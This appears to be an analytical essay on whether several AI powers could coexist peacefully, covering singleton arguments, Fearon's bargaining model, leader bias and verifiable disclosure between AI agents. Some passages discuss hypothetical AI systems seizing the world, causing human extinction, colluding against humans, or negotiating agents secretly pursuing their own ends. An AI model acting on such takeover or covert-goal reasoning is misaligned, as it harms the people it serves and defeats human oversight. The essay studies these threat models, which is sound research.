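# Could many AI powers avoid war? Bargaining, trade and the decline of great-power war

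## The claim that many AI powers could live in peace

Advanced artificial intelligence may give rise to many powers. Several states and companies are already building it, and many researchers expect AI systems that pursue their own goals. Writers on the subject have disagreed for about twenty years about what would happen if many such powers existed at once. Some expect ruinous conflict, or a race that ends nearly as badly, unless one power rules the rest. Others expect the powers to settle most of their disputes peacefully, for roughly the same reasons that countries and firms usually do.

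The usual word for the single ruler, *singleton*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The idea is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nobody could stop, or even a moral code that enough people enforced on everyone else.

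In a *multipolar AI world*, by contrast, several AI actors hold power and none can dictate to the rest. An AI actor can be a state or firm that commands advanced AI, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, provided it can both bargain and use force. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of such worlds, describes a range from a few governments with national AI projects to a dense network of AI agents, people and hybrid organisations working under shared rules.

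### The case for a single ruler

The argument for a singleton starts with arms races, which a singleton would end because it would have no rivals. Suppose several AI actors would all prefer that nobody build some terrible weapon. Each knows that if it holds back and a rival does not, it will be at the rival's mercy, and no higher authority can punish the rival for cheating. So they all build the weapon. Bostrom thinks such problems may have no solution while the world has many independent agencies at the top level, and adds that arms races are costly even when no war follows. AI adds to the worry because a modest lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and keep doing so. Every actor would then have to race for that lead, and an actor that was losing would have a reason to attack while it still could.

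Bostrom's own position is milder than this argument may suggest. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he also warned of the danger of a bad one, since all of civilisation would depend on it. Unlike a badly run state, a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake or invade it, and its people would have nowhere to emigrate. Trying to create one by force while others can still resist could start the war that the singleton was supposed to prevent.

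Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, took a harder line in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) had complained that people can frame any big technology as a total war, and that this framing is self-fulfilling, because once a substantial group believes the other side will accept nothing short of total victory, everyone else has to fight on those terms. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on the technology, whatever people believe about it. On a smooth technological landscape, nobody pulls far ahead. On a steep one, sharing discoveries keeps any one participant from dominating. But if the landscape has cliffs, a participant may share everything up to some date, make one more discovery, and find that it can take over the world. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in this last category. He then imagined an AI system, indifferent to people,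 that has just gained such an advantage and can get a payoff of 10 by trading or 1,000 by taking the universe.

Hanson wanted an argument that AI differs so much from earlier technologies. The payoffs do not provide one, because the advantage is built into them. They also do not show that equals would fight. Yudkowsky was claiming that a multipolar AI world would be unlikely to last, not that it would be violent.

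Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that automated warfare between states would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments might each expect to win, and sudden progress could make one of them fear that its rival was about to gain a permanent lead. But they also say AI could help keep the peace by easing scarcity, monitoring arms control agreements, reducing human misjudgement and perhaps making promises binding. They conclude that the net effect is very hard to predict.

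### The reply, and who makes it

Optimists reply with three arguments. First, war destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful division that both prefer to fighting (the set of such divisions is the bargaining range). Second, trade adds to the losses from war, since an attacker also loses its customers and suppliers. Third, wars between great powers have become rare, even though those powers remain heavily armed and have no ruler above them. The first argument is a deduction from assumptions about the parties, the second concerns the size of their losses, and the third rests on a historical record that several different causes might explain.

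Matthew Barnett, of the startup Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI systems, has argued the first part most forcefully for AI. He argues that war is usually more damaging, risky and wasteful than compromise for rational parties who are adequately informed and able to negotiate, even if their values conflict. Economists routinely model people as caring nothing for strangers, and firms and countries likewise, without concluding that they will all fight. An AI system that wanted only paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. It might well prefer that to a coup, which could fail and would become harder to keep secret with each ally it recruited. Barnett adds that AI systems have some reason not to establish a custom of robbing the old and weak, because they will themselves become obsolete as better ones arrive.

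Barnett offers this as a tendency. He allows that war can follow when the parties are uncertain about each other's strength, when they cannot commit themselves to a deal, or when they want something that cannot be divided, though he sees no good reason to expect these conditions between people and advanced AI. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 percent, if transformative AI arrives this century. (An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended.)

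Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing participant in these debates, was not persuaded, and pointed out in a comment thread with Barnett that scholars still disagree about what causes human wars and that many small departures from the simplest model do predict fighting. Suppose the AI side thinks it has a 99 percent chance of winning, while people think they have a 50 percent chance. Together the two sides expect 149 percent of what there is to divide, so no offer can satisfy both unless war would be enormously destructive. Barnett replied that people are already irrational, yet most of them are not living in a war zone at any given moment, and asked why replacing one irrational party with a more rational one should make things worse.

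Wei Dai answered that people have long experience of fighting each other but none of fighting AI, so their estimates could be wildly off. Wei Dai also asked how people who accept a deal today can know that the AI side will not dispossess them later, when it is stronger still. This objection seems to me harder to answer, and it does not depend on anybody being irrational. Even a workable guarantee might look like a trick. Wei Dai also thought that people who consume much and produce little would make tempting victims, as landlords did after communist revolutions.

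The thread partly prompted the philosopher Simon Goldstein to write *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Goldstein agrees with Barnett that most conflicts end without war because war is wasteful, but his conclusion is much closer to Wei Dai's. He argues that the model predicts peace only where the parties agree about their chances of victory and can trust each other to keep a bargain, and he thinks both conditions are unusually likely to fail between AI and humanity. He and Barnett therefore disagree about how often the exceptions would arise.

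Barnett relies less on history than a summary of the reply might suggest. He offers several possible reasons for the relative peace of the present century, including greater wealth, long-distance trade, older populations and votes for women, but has little confidence in any of them. Wei Dai suspected that human empathy also contributes, in which case the historical record would be a poor guide to how AI systems without empathy would behave. Barnett objected that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. That is a reason to doubt that empathy caused the decline in war, but it doesn't settle whether peace could survive without empathy.

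The economist Garett Jones has made a shorter version of the argument from trade. He says that powerful people and institutions today find it better to make deals with the powerless than to destroy them. *AGI and War*, a post written in reply, grants that this is reasonable but points out that human work currently accounts for most of the value of production, so anyone who kills the workers destroys the most valuable thing there is to take. Machines that can do the work would weaken this reason to spare them.

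### Whether Hanson argues the same

Hanson often appears as the economist on the optimistic side, and his position partly overlaps with Barnett's. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares future robots to immigrants. He argues that a country should want newcomers who are capable and law-abiding, and need not care much what else they want. Once robots far surpass people, he thinks the better comparison is choosing a country to retire to, where it matters most that the inhabitants respect your property. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) comes closest to the three-part reply. It argues that trade, contract, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who differ greatly, and that the rate of war has fallen over the last few centuries, though nobody can guarantee that this trend will continue.

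So Hanson makes the argument from trade and a guarded version of the argument from history, but he makes little use of the claim that informed rivals should find a deal because war is wasteful. He puts more weight on institutions for making commitments and monitoring what others do, and he wants people and robots to live intermingled under the same law. This is a hopeful picture of one society with many kinds of member, but it has little bearing on several armed powers with no common law above them.

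### Three kinds of AI actor

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish three cases. In the first, *states armed with AI* face each other, and people still decide on war and peace. In the second, *AI agents bargain for human principals*, as a lawyer negotiates for a client. In the third, there may be *AI systems with goals of their own* that bargain or fight for themselves.

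The bargaining model and the evidence on trade and great-power war originally concerned human states. Rendall and colleagues also focus on states when they ask how AI changes the risk of war, as does *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage. Barnett and Goldstein applied the bargaining model to AI systems with their own goals, but they asked about peace between such systems and humanity, so neither argument directly answers whether several AI powers could live in peace with each other. Hanson's essays also concern robots with their own values. DiGiovanni makes a different sort of argument, about agents and principals, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. DiGiovanni observes that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, and uses "bargaining"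 to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from litigation to diplomacy between national AI projects.

An argument built for one case may not apply to another. The historical record bears fairly directly on states armed with AI, because those are still states, but it is at best an analogy for AI systems with their own goals. Goldstein notes that people limit their wars by using shared landmarks such as borders, cities, and the line between soldiers and civilians, and AI systems may have no cities or civilians. Similarly, an agent's power to bind itself may do little for two governments that leave the final decision to humans. The cases can also overlap. A negotiating agent that secretly pursues its own ends belongs with the AI systems that have their own goals, even if its employer believes otherwise.

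War should be defined broadly here. Goldstein counts any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal, and expects much of the fighting between AI systems and people to be digital, over information or control of parts of the internet. Rendall and colleagues discuss cyberattacks on a rival's AI programme as well as strikes on its data centres. It makes sense to count a campaign of sabotage that shut down power grids and ruined computing equipment, because it would waste resources much as bombing does, even if nobody fired a shot. But great powers that have not fought each other openly for decades still break into each other's networks, so including sabotage makes the record of peace look less impressive and weakens the optimists' case.

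### Peace among AI powers and the fate of people

Even a lasting peace among AI powers might turn out badly for everyone else, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem* makes the best-known argument that several powers would be safer for people. Suppose each new AI system that is strategic, power-seeking and eventually superintelligent has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have roughly a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

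The step from one system to many is sound only if each system's chance of being friendly is roughly independent of the others'. If the systems all come from similar training methods, they may share the same faults, and "10 percent" could mean a 10 percent chance that nearly all of them are friendly and a 90 percent chance that almost none are. Adding more systems would not help much in that case. Even if the chances are independent, the friendly tenth might be too weak to protect anyone.

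Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that long, indecisive fighting among AI systems could make humanity a civilian casualty, even if many of the systems were friendly. If such fighting were likely enough, gambling on a single system might be safer. Their preference for a multipolar AI world is tentative and depends on persistent conflict being rare.

The economist Henry Thompson gives a different reason to welcome rival AI powers, even if none of them is friendly. His *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) models superintelligent systems that care nothing for people but want what people produce. If people can move from one system's territory to another's, a system that takes too much drives them away and loses future income, so it takes less. But peace among the AI powers could hurt people if it included an agreement to return anyone who fled, because the systems would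 then lose this reason to take less. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises a similar possibility, that several advanced AI systems might cooperate with each other against humans.

A deal between people and AI also need not be generous. Suppose an AI system were certain to defeat humanity but would lose one thousandth of everything at stake by fighting. It would then prefer war to any settlement that left people with more than that thousandth. Barnett holds that the economic models still apply when one side is much stronger, whereas Goldstein thinks they stop being interesting when the gap becomes extreme, as between humans and ants. They could both be right in this example, because a deal exists but offers the weaker side almost nothing. One proposal to improve the terms, from Salib and Goldstein (2026), is to let AI systems own property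 and make contracts, so that they have more to gain from dealing with people.

Competition could also do harm without war or hostility to people. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In one of his examples, digital minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions, and rivalry gradually selects those that work hardest, until their goals have drifted far from anything their makers wanted. Assadi thinks that a world government could prevent this, as could defences so strong that each community could ignore its competitors, or an agreement among the powers to give up practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. A treaty that only forbade attack would not be enough, because the powers would still compete in other ways.

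## Why costly war leaves room for a deal

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard form of the argument that informed rivals should settle. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) starts from the puzzle that wars keep happening even though everybody knows they are costly. Historians often explain a war by showing that whoever started it expected to gain, but Fearon thought this left out the hard part, which is explaining why the two sides didn't settle beforehand. If two countries fight over a province and end up splitting it down the middle, both would have done better to agree on that split first and avoid the deaths and destruction.

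### The bargaining range

Two sides, A and B, dispute something, such as a territory, which we can represent as a line from 0 to 1. A point x on the line is the share that goes to A, and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting also costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the territory. On average, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

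A prefers peace if its share is larger than p − cA. B prefers peace if its share is larger than 1 − p − cB, which means A's share is smaller than p + cB. Any x between p − cA and p + cB therefore suits both of them better than war. The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so a deal is possible as long as fighting costs something.

In Fearon's example, two parties can split $100 however they like, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70 is better for both than fighting. That range is $40 wide because fighting would cost the two parties $40 in total.

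Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the stakes, so the cost is high for two countries with little to gain from each other, even if the fighting would do little damage. As the stakes grow, the same damage counts for less. Damage of $20 is a fifth of a $100 prize but only a fiftieth of a $1,000 prize. AI could lower the relative cost of war even if weapons stayed the same, if the powers came to believe that they were competing for control of the whole future.

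Fearon used the model against two popular explanations of war. One is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, had argued that wars occur because nothing prevents them. But anarchy only explains why A is free to attack, not why A and B would pass up a settlement that both prefer. The argument that AI powers must fight because nobody rules them has the same gap. Fearon did think anarchy mattered in a more specific way, because some promises are not believable when nobody can enforce them.

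The other explanation, that a side fights when it expects to gain, is incomplete. Suppose A currently holds $10 of the $100 and B holds $90. War is worth $30 to A, so A expects to gain by attacking. But war would leave B with only $30, so B should prefer to give A another $30, which leaves A with $40 and B with $60. A's expected gain explains why A makes a demand, but not why B would refuse it.

### What the result assumes

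Fearon assumed that there is a true probability of victory and that both sides know it exists, even if their estimates of it differ. If each were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both parties $80. Rational parties who disagree this much must have different information, and they have reasons to hide it.

He also assumed that neither side likes to gamble, meaning that each likes a certain half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If the sides actively dislike risk, the range of deals both would accept is wider. Someone who values money by its square root would accept a sure $25 in place of an even chance of $100, so two such people with equal chances of winning $100 could agree on any split that gives each at least $25, even if fighting cost nothing. The stake must also be divisible, or the parties must be able to make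 up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere.

The last assumption is that each side behaves like one person, who both decides to go to war and suffers from it. Fearon set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer, though he believed such cases were very important in practice.

### When machines do the fighting

Suppose machines replace soldiers and the cost of fighting over the $100 falls from $20 to $2 a side. War is now worth $48 to each party, and the bargaining range shrinks to splits that give each side between $48 and $52. Two perfectly informed negotiators would still find a deal, so a narrow range does not cause war by itself.

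A less costly war leaves much less room for error. If two sides dispute a prize worth $100 and war would cost each of them $20, a deal both would accept exists as long as neither puts its own chance of winning above 70 percent. If war would cost each side $2, the limit is 52 percent.

Existing arrangements are also less stable when war is cheap. Suppose the two sides agreed to an even split years ago and haven't renegotiated it. If war costs each side $20, neither would gain by attacking as long as A's chance of winning stays between 30 and 70 percent. If it costs each side $2, a 53 percent chance is enough to make A demand a new deal. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) lists two prerequisites for war between rational parties: the cost must not be overwhelming, and bargaining must fail. Peace can therefore survive a good deal of bad diplomacy when war would be ruinous, but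 if AI made war cheap, peace would depend on bargaining that worked nearly every time.

If only A has the machines, its cost falls to $2 while B's stays at $20, and the range runs from $48 to $70 for A. This rules out the deals that were best for B. Amy Zegart, a Stanford security scholar, expects armed drones to do something like this. In Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she says that drones let a state fight for longer, which makes its threat to keep fighting more believable, particularly against a state without drones. The threatened state may then concede rather than go to war.

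In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that uncrewed weapons will make leaders readier to use force, because an invasion that kills few of the attacker's own people meets less opposition at home. Between equals, they expect more low-intensity clashes, any of which might escalate. They make the generous assumption that the weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, and note that even if each war killed fewer people, more wars could still mean more deaths overall. The question is partly empirical, though, and they argue from incentives without measuring how often leaders choose war.

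The best evidence comes from research on drones. Surveys reviewed by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg find that American presidents, security officials and the public are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Much less was known about what happens after the aircraft are sent, so Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience for *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. None of the drone teams recommended retaliatory military strikes, while all three of the other teams did.

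There were only seven games, but if the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that wanted strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. A survey experiment with military officers had a similar result, and some real cases fit the pattern. In 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it.

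Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but each clash less likely to escalate. That is roughly what one would expect if little is at stake in sending a machine or losing one. This is only modest comfort for a multipolar AI world, because if sustained sabotage counts as war, the optimists also need to rule out a steady run of small attacks. Lin-Greenberg also warns of moral hazard, since leaders who think they can use force at little risk may get into more confrontations, and one of these could go badly wrong.

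It is also unclear whether the restraint would carry over to weapons that choose their own targets. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question. In a profile, Ken Shulman describes Lin-Greenberg's worrying finding that security experts were more likely to retaliate when a rival's AI killed their troops by mistake than when a human analyst made the error. Lin-Greenberg suspects they were angry at the rival for leaving a life-or-death decision to a machine.

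The war in Ukraine gives reason to doubt that the cost of war will fall to near $2. According to Goxho (2026), drones now inflict around three-quarters of Russia's battlefield casualties, and Russian soldiers advance in twos and threes to avoid them. Ukraine suffers at least 100 drone strikes a day, with a severe toll on civilians. Drones have made it cheap to kill, but that doesn't make war cheap, because A's cost depends largely on the damage B's weapons can do to A. A weapon that spares A's pilots may also make it easier for B to hit A's soldiers and power stations. The cost would fall to near $2 only if the machines mainly destroyed each other.

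Drone attacks in conflict zones rose by about 4,000 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to Just Security's *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians*, but much of that increase could come from armies using drones in wars they would have fought anyway. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has published a more direct argument that drones may bring about civil wars, and make them longer and deadlier, by denying governments a quick victory. If so, the availability of cheap weapons could lead to expensive wars.

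Cyberattacks may come closer to war with small losses, because the attacker risks no soldiers and may escape notice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI improves attack more than defence, coercion by cyberattack could become cheaper, more widespread and harder to detect. The victim could still suffer large losses, and so could the attacker if the victim identified it and had the same tools to strike back.

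### Leaders who gain while others pay

Everything so far treats each side as one person. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli dropped that assumption in *Political Bias and War* (2007). They define a leader's *political bias* as the leader's share of the country's gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who would receive 30 percent of the spoils but owns 10 percent of the wealth at risk has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs the war as the whole country would. The gains can include glory or a better chance of re-election. A politician who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

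In this model, two countries whose leaders are both unbiased (a bias of 1) never fight if they can pay each other and keep their word. Bias can lead to war even when everybody knows the odds. In one of the paper's examples, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's original wealth. An unbiased leader expects to gain 20 and lose 30, so does not want to fight. A leader with a bias of 3 feels the gain of 20 as 60, so wants to fight. If only one leader has this bias, the other country can prevent the war by paying 10, which equals its expected net loss from fighting. If both leaders have it, no payment works, because the leader who pays still wants to fight.

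In the example, the country with the aggressive leader collected 10 without fighting, so citizens may do well to choose a leader more warlike than they are. Jackson and Morelli show how this choice can lead to war. Suppose the country picks its leader before anybody knows how much a victory would bring. If the spoils turn out to be 60 percent of the loser's wealth instead of 40, the same leader wants a payment of nearly 17. The other side will still pay no more than 10, so the two countries fight a war that neither population wanted.

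Cheap weapons make all this worse. If two countries have equal wealth and strength and neither pays the other, peace holds only if each leader's bias is at most 1 + 2C/G, where C is the fraction of its wealth that a country loses by fighting and G is the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner takes. With the numbers above, the limit is 1.5. If machines cut C from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit falls to 1.05, and almost any leader who gains slightly more from war than the public does becomes a danger.

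AI agents loyal to a leader could raise the bias itself. Leaders who depend on a broad coalition have a lot to lose from a failed war, and even a dictator needs soldiers willing to fight. A ruler whose army and police are obedient machines needs fewer people's consent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that such forces would threaten representative government at home, and that having fewer humans on the battlefield would make it harder for journalists and civilian overseers to learn what was happening. A leader could then hide a war's costs as well as avoid them.

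More concentrated power doesn't always mean more bias, because bias is the ratio of a leader's share of a war's gains to their share of its losses. A ruler who owned the entire country would collect all the spoils but also bear all the material losses, and might bargain sensibly with other such rulers. A leader who takes most of the gains but owns little of what the war destroys is more dangerous. A ruler who no longer needs people as workers, soldiers or voters may also give little weight to their deaths.

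A similar problem arises when AI agents bargain for people. A government or firm might deliberately build a negotiator that overvalues winning, for the same reason that voters might elect a hawk, and a developer can adjust an agent more precisely than voters can pick a politician. If both sides did this, they could end up like the two leaders with a bias of 3, who have no deal that both would accept.

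### What the weaker side gets

The deal can still be lopsided. By the same algebra, B can get at most 1 − p + cA, its own chance of winning plus A's cost of fighting. If A has a 99 percent chance of winning and would lose 2 percent of the stake by fighting, B gets at most 3 percent. It may get less, because the model doesn't determine where in the range the parties settle. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it need give B only slightly more than B could expect from fighting, which in this example is 1 percent minus B's cost of fighting.

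B's own suffering only makes it willing to accept worse terms. A weak party's protection is the damage it can do to a strong one, so it has a reason to look for ways of doing damage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that countries without autonomous weapons, unable to deter an attacker by killing its soldiers, may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians instead. These methods would increase the attacker's losses again, which would widen the bargaining range.

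As A's chance of winning approaches certainty and its cost of fighting approaches zero, the best deal B can get shrinks to nothing, which supports Goldstein's remark about humans and ants. A party that can take everything without loss has no selfish reason to bargain. It would spare the other side only because of its values or because it doesn't want what the other side has. This seriously limits how much reassurance people facing a much stronger AI system can take from the model, but it matters less between AI powers of comparable strength.

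Even where the strong side has something to lose, the weak side may have to pay heavily for peace. Under Jackson and Morelli's figures, war destroys a tenth of each side's wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. A country with wealth of 100 that is certain to defeat a neighbour with wealth of 50 would win 20 at a cost of 10, while the neighbour would lose 25. If the strong country can commit itself not to attack, any payment between 10 and 25 is better for both than war. If it can't, a payment of 10 isn't enough, because the strong country would then have 110 and the weak one 40, and an attack would still bring in 16 at a cost of 11. The weak country has to hand over 20 of its original 50 before attacking it stops being profitable.

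## Hidden strength and how AI agents could reveal it

Two sides can miss a deal that both prefer to war because neither knows exactly where the bargaining range lies. Each has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight, such as how good its troops are or how much damage its leaders would accept, that the other side lacks. Wrong guesses about these things could explain many wars, but Fearon thought this explanation was incomplete because it leaves open why governments don't simply tell each other what they know. If two governments estimate the odds differently, each should suspect that the other knows something it doesn't. Comparing notes would bring their estimates together, and they could then settle.

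Fearon answers that each side wants good terms as well as peace. A weak state will claim to be strong if that wins it concessions, so the listener learns nothing from a claim that a weak state could make as easily as a strong one. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted three days earlier that Russia would bluster, and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

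States sometimes have an incentive to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and it knew how far its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have made concessions, and most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians would not have believed a mere boast, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

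### A gamble that can end in war

Suppose A's chance of winning a war against B is either 0.3 or 0.7. A knows which, while B thinks the two equally likely. War would cost each side 0.1 of the stake. B makes a single offer, which A accepts if it is at least as good as fighting. War is therefore worth 0.6 to a strong A and 0.2 to a weak one.

B can offer 0.6, which A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and keep 0.4. Or B can offer 0.2. If A is weak, it accepts, and B keeps 0.8. If A is strong, it fights, and B gets its 0.3 chance of victory minus the 0.1 cost of war, or 0.2. The low offer gives B 0.5 on average, more than the certain 0.4, so B makes it, and war follows half the time.

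B has made no mistake here. It knows that its offer may start a war, and that if A turns out to be strong, both sides would have preferred a split that gave A 0.7. It takes the risk because the safe offer would give a weak A more than is needed to avoid war.

With these numbers, B gambles if it thinks the chance that A is strong is below two-thirds. B is more willing to gamble when war has a lower cost. If machines cut that cost from 0.1 to 0.02 a side, B gambles unless it is about 91 percent sure that A is strong. When the bargaining range is that narrow, a negotiator who has to guess the other side's strength may prefer to risk making an offer outside it.

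This can happen even when the two sides agree about the odds. B may know exactly how likely A is to win but not how much A minds its losses. That could be a serious problem with AI systems that pursue their own goals, because nobody has yet seen how such a system weighs the loss of hardware or of copies of itself.

A strong A can try to prove its strength by doing something that a weak A would not dare to do. States build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliances and make public threats that their leaders would be embarrassed to back down from. Fearon notes that such signals can increase the danger of war. Mobilising is convincing partly because it might lead to war, so a state that would rather not fight is less willing to do it. A rising state may even seek a war to show that others have underrated it.

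### What an AI agent could show

AI agents might be able to prove their strength in a way that human generals cannot. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that artificial general intelligences (AIs with broadly human abilities) could make copies of themselves and let their rivals inspect the copies. Clifton sees this as one reason for optimism.

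Once a state can prove its strength, its rival can learn something from its silence. Suppose A's chance of winning could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, all equally likely, and the two sides would settle by giving A a share equal to its apparent chance. If A shows nothing, B assumes the average, 0.5, so A does better to prove its chance if it is 0.7. B can then infer that a silent A has a chance of 0.3 or 0.5 and will give it only 0.4, so A also gains from proving a chance of 0.5. Only at 0.3 does A have nothing to gain from proof, so B can infer from silence that A's chance is 0.3. Economists call this *unraveling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of the argument in 1981. If the argument holds, the possibility of proof is enough to reveal each side's strength, without a treaty that requires disclosure.

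This argument does not always hold. If B isn't sure that A can prove its strength, A's silence may mean only that it can't. Disclosure may also have drawbacks for A. And A must gain something from disclosure, which depends on who sets the terms. When B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the earlier example, a strong A ends up with 0.6 whether it proves its strength or fights, so even a small drawback is enough to keep it quiet.

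*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines a case in which a country can prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also learn which of two locations is its weak point. A rival would gain by attacking the weak point but lose more by attacking the other location, so it attacks neither if the odds are even. After an inspection, it would know which one to attack.

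Suppose, for illustration, that a successful strike at the weak point would reduce A's payoff by 0.15. A strong A gets 0.45 if it admits inspectors (0.6 minus 0.15) and 0.6 if it keeps them out and fights. It therefore keeps them out, and B cannot distinguish it from a weak A. If B thinks a strong A is sufficiently unlikely, it makes the low offer, which leads to war whenever A is strong. Japan had much the same problem in 1904.

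The difficulty goes away if A can prove its strength without revealing the weak point. This is sometimes easy with AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Anybody competent can check a proof, a much weaker system could not have produced it, and it tells a rival very little about how to attack the system that did. But it only shows a minimum level of mathematical ability, which may have little to do with winning a war. A power whose strength lay in secret ways into its rival's computer networks could not reveal them as safely, because the rival would close them.

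### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure for cases in which a side cannot reveal its strength without also revealing a weakness. Each side submits a program that fixes in advance what it will reveal and how it will act, depending on the programs the others submit. A's program discloses A's private information only if B's program commits B to accept the agreed division and not exploit the weakness. If B submits any other program, A's program reveals nothing to B and takes whatever action holds B to the lowest payoff.

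They prove that programs like these can sustain any feasible outcome in which each side, given what it privately knows, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. This includes deals that waste nothing on war. B cannot gain by withholding its promise, because it would then learn nothing and face the punishment. A can disclose safely because B's program rules out using the knowledge before B learns where the weak point is.

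The result goes further than earlier theory because A cannot lie. When negotiators can report their strength but not prove it, a workable deal must give no one a reason to misreport it, and in some bargaining problems no efficient deal meets that condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that any disclosure is true, so they don't need the condition.

If A's program discloses only when B's cooperates, and B's cooperates only when A's discloses, each could wait for the other forever. One fix is for each program to cooperate only with programs that it recognises exactly, but it would then punish an equally peaceful program with different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton's more flexible program runs the other side's program to see what it would do, and with a small probability it cooperates without checking, which ends the chain of mutual simulation. A side can sometimes profit by cheating, but if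 the probability is 1 percent, its expected gain is at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

The theorem requires that the programs really control what the two sides do, that both sides start from the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and that they share a source of random numbers neither can rig. DiGiovanni and Clifton grant that neither human institutions nor AI systems have such abilities yet, and offer the result as an ideal to work towards. The theorem shows that a peaceful arrangement is available, but not that the sides will choose it. They may favour different divisions, and developers who never consulted each other may build agents that cannot read each other's programs. The result also depends heavily on B's binding promise, and such promises bring dangers of their own.

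### Whether the copy is genuine

Suppose A hands B a copy of the AI system that runs its forces. B needs to know whether this is the system it would face. A could have edited the copy to look stronger or more peaceful, or handed over a perfect copy while keeping a more powerful system elsewhere. Letting B read the system directly from the machines running it would help B detect edits but not a hidden system, since B would still have to know about all of A's machines. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the difficulty of showing that shared code governs a party's behaviour is an obstacle to their scheme. A trusted outsider could host the system or certify the copy, but one attraction of the scheme was that powers with no authority above them could use it without an outsider.

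Inspection is also dangerous for the side that allows it, because code can reveal the secrets that A wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each side could put a copy of its agent into a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what both programs had agreed to release. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents. They describe the box as a security mechanism rather than a mediator. Both powers would still have to trust whoever built it, but cryptographic methods that let parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs might reduce the trust required.

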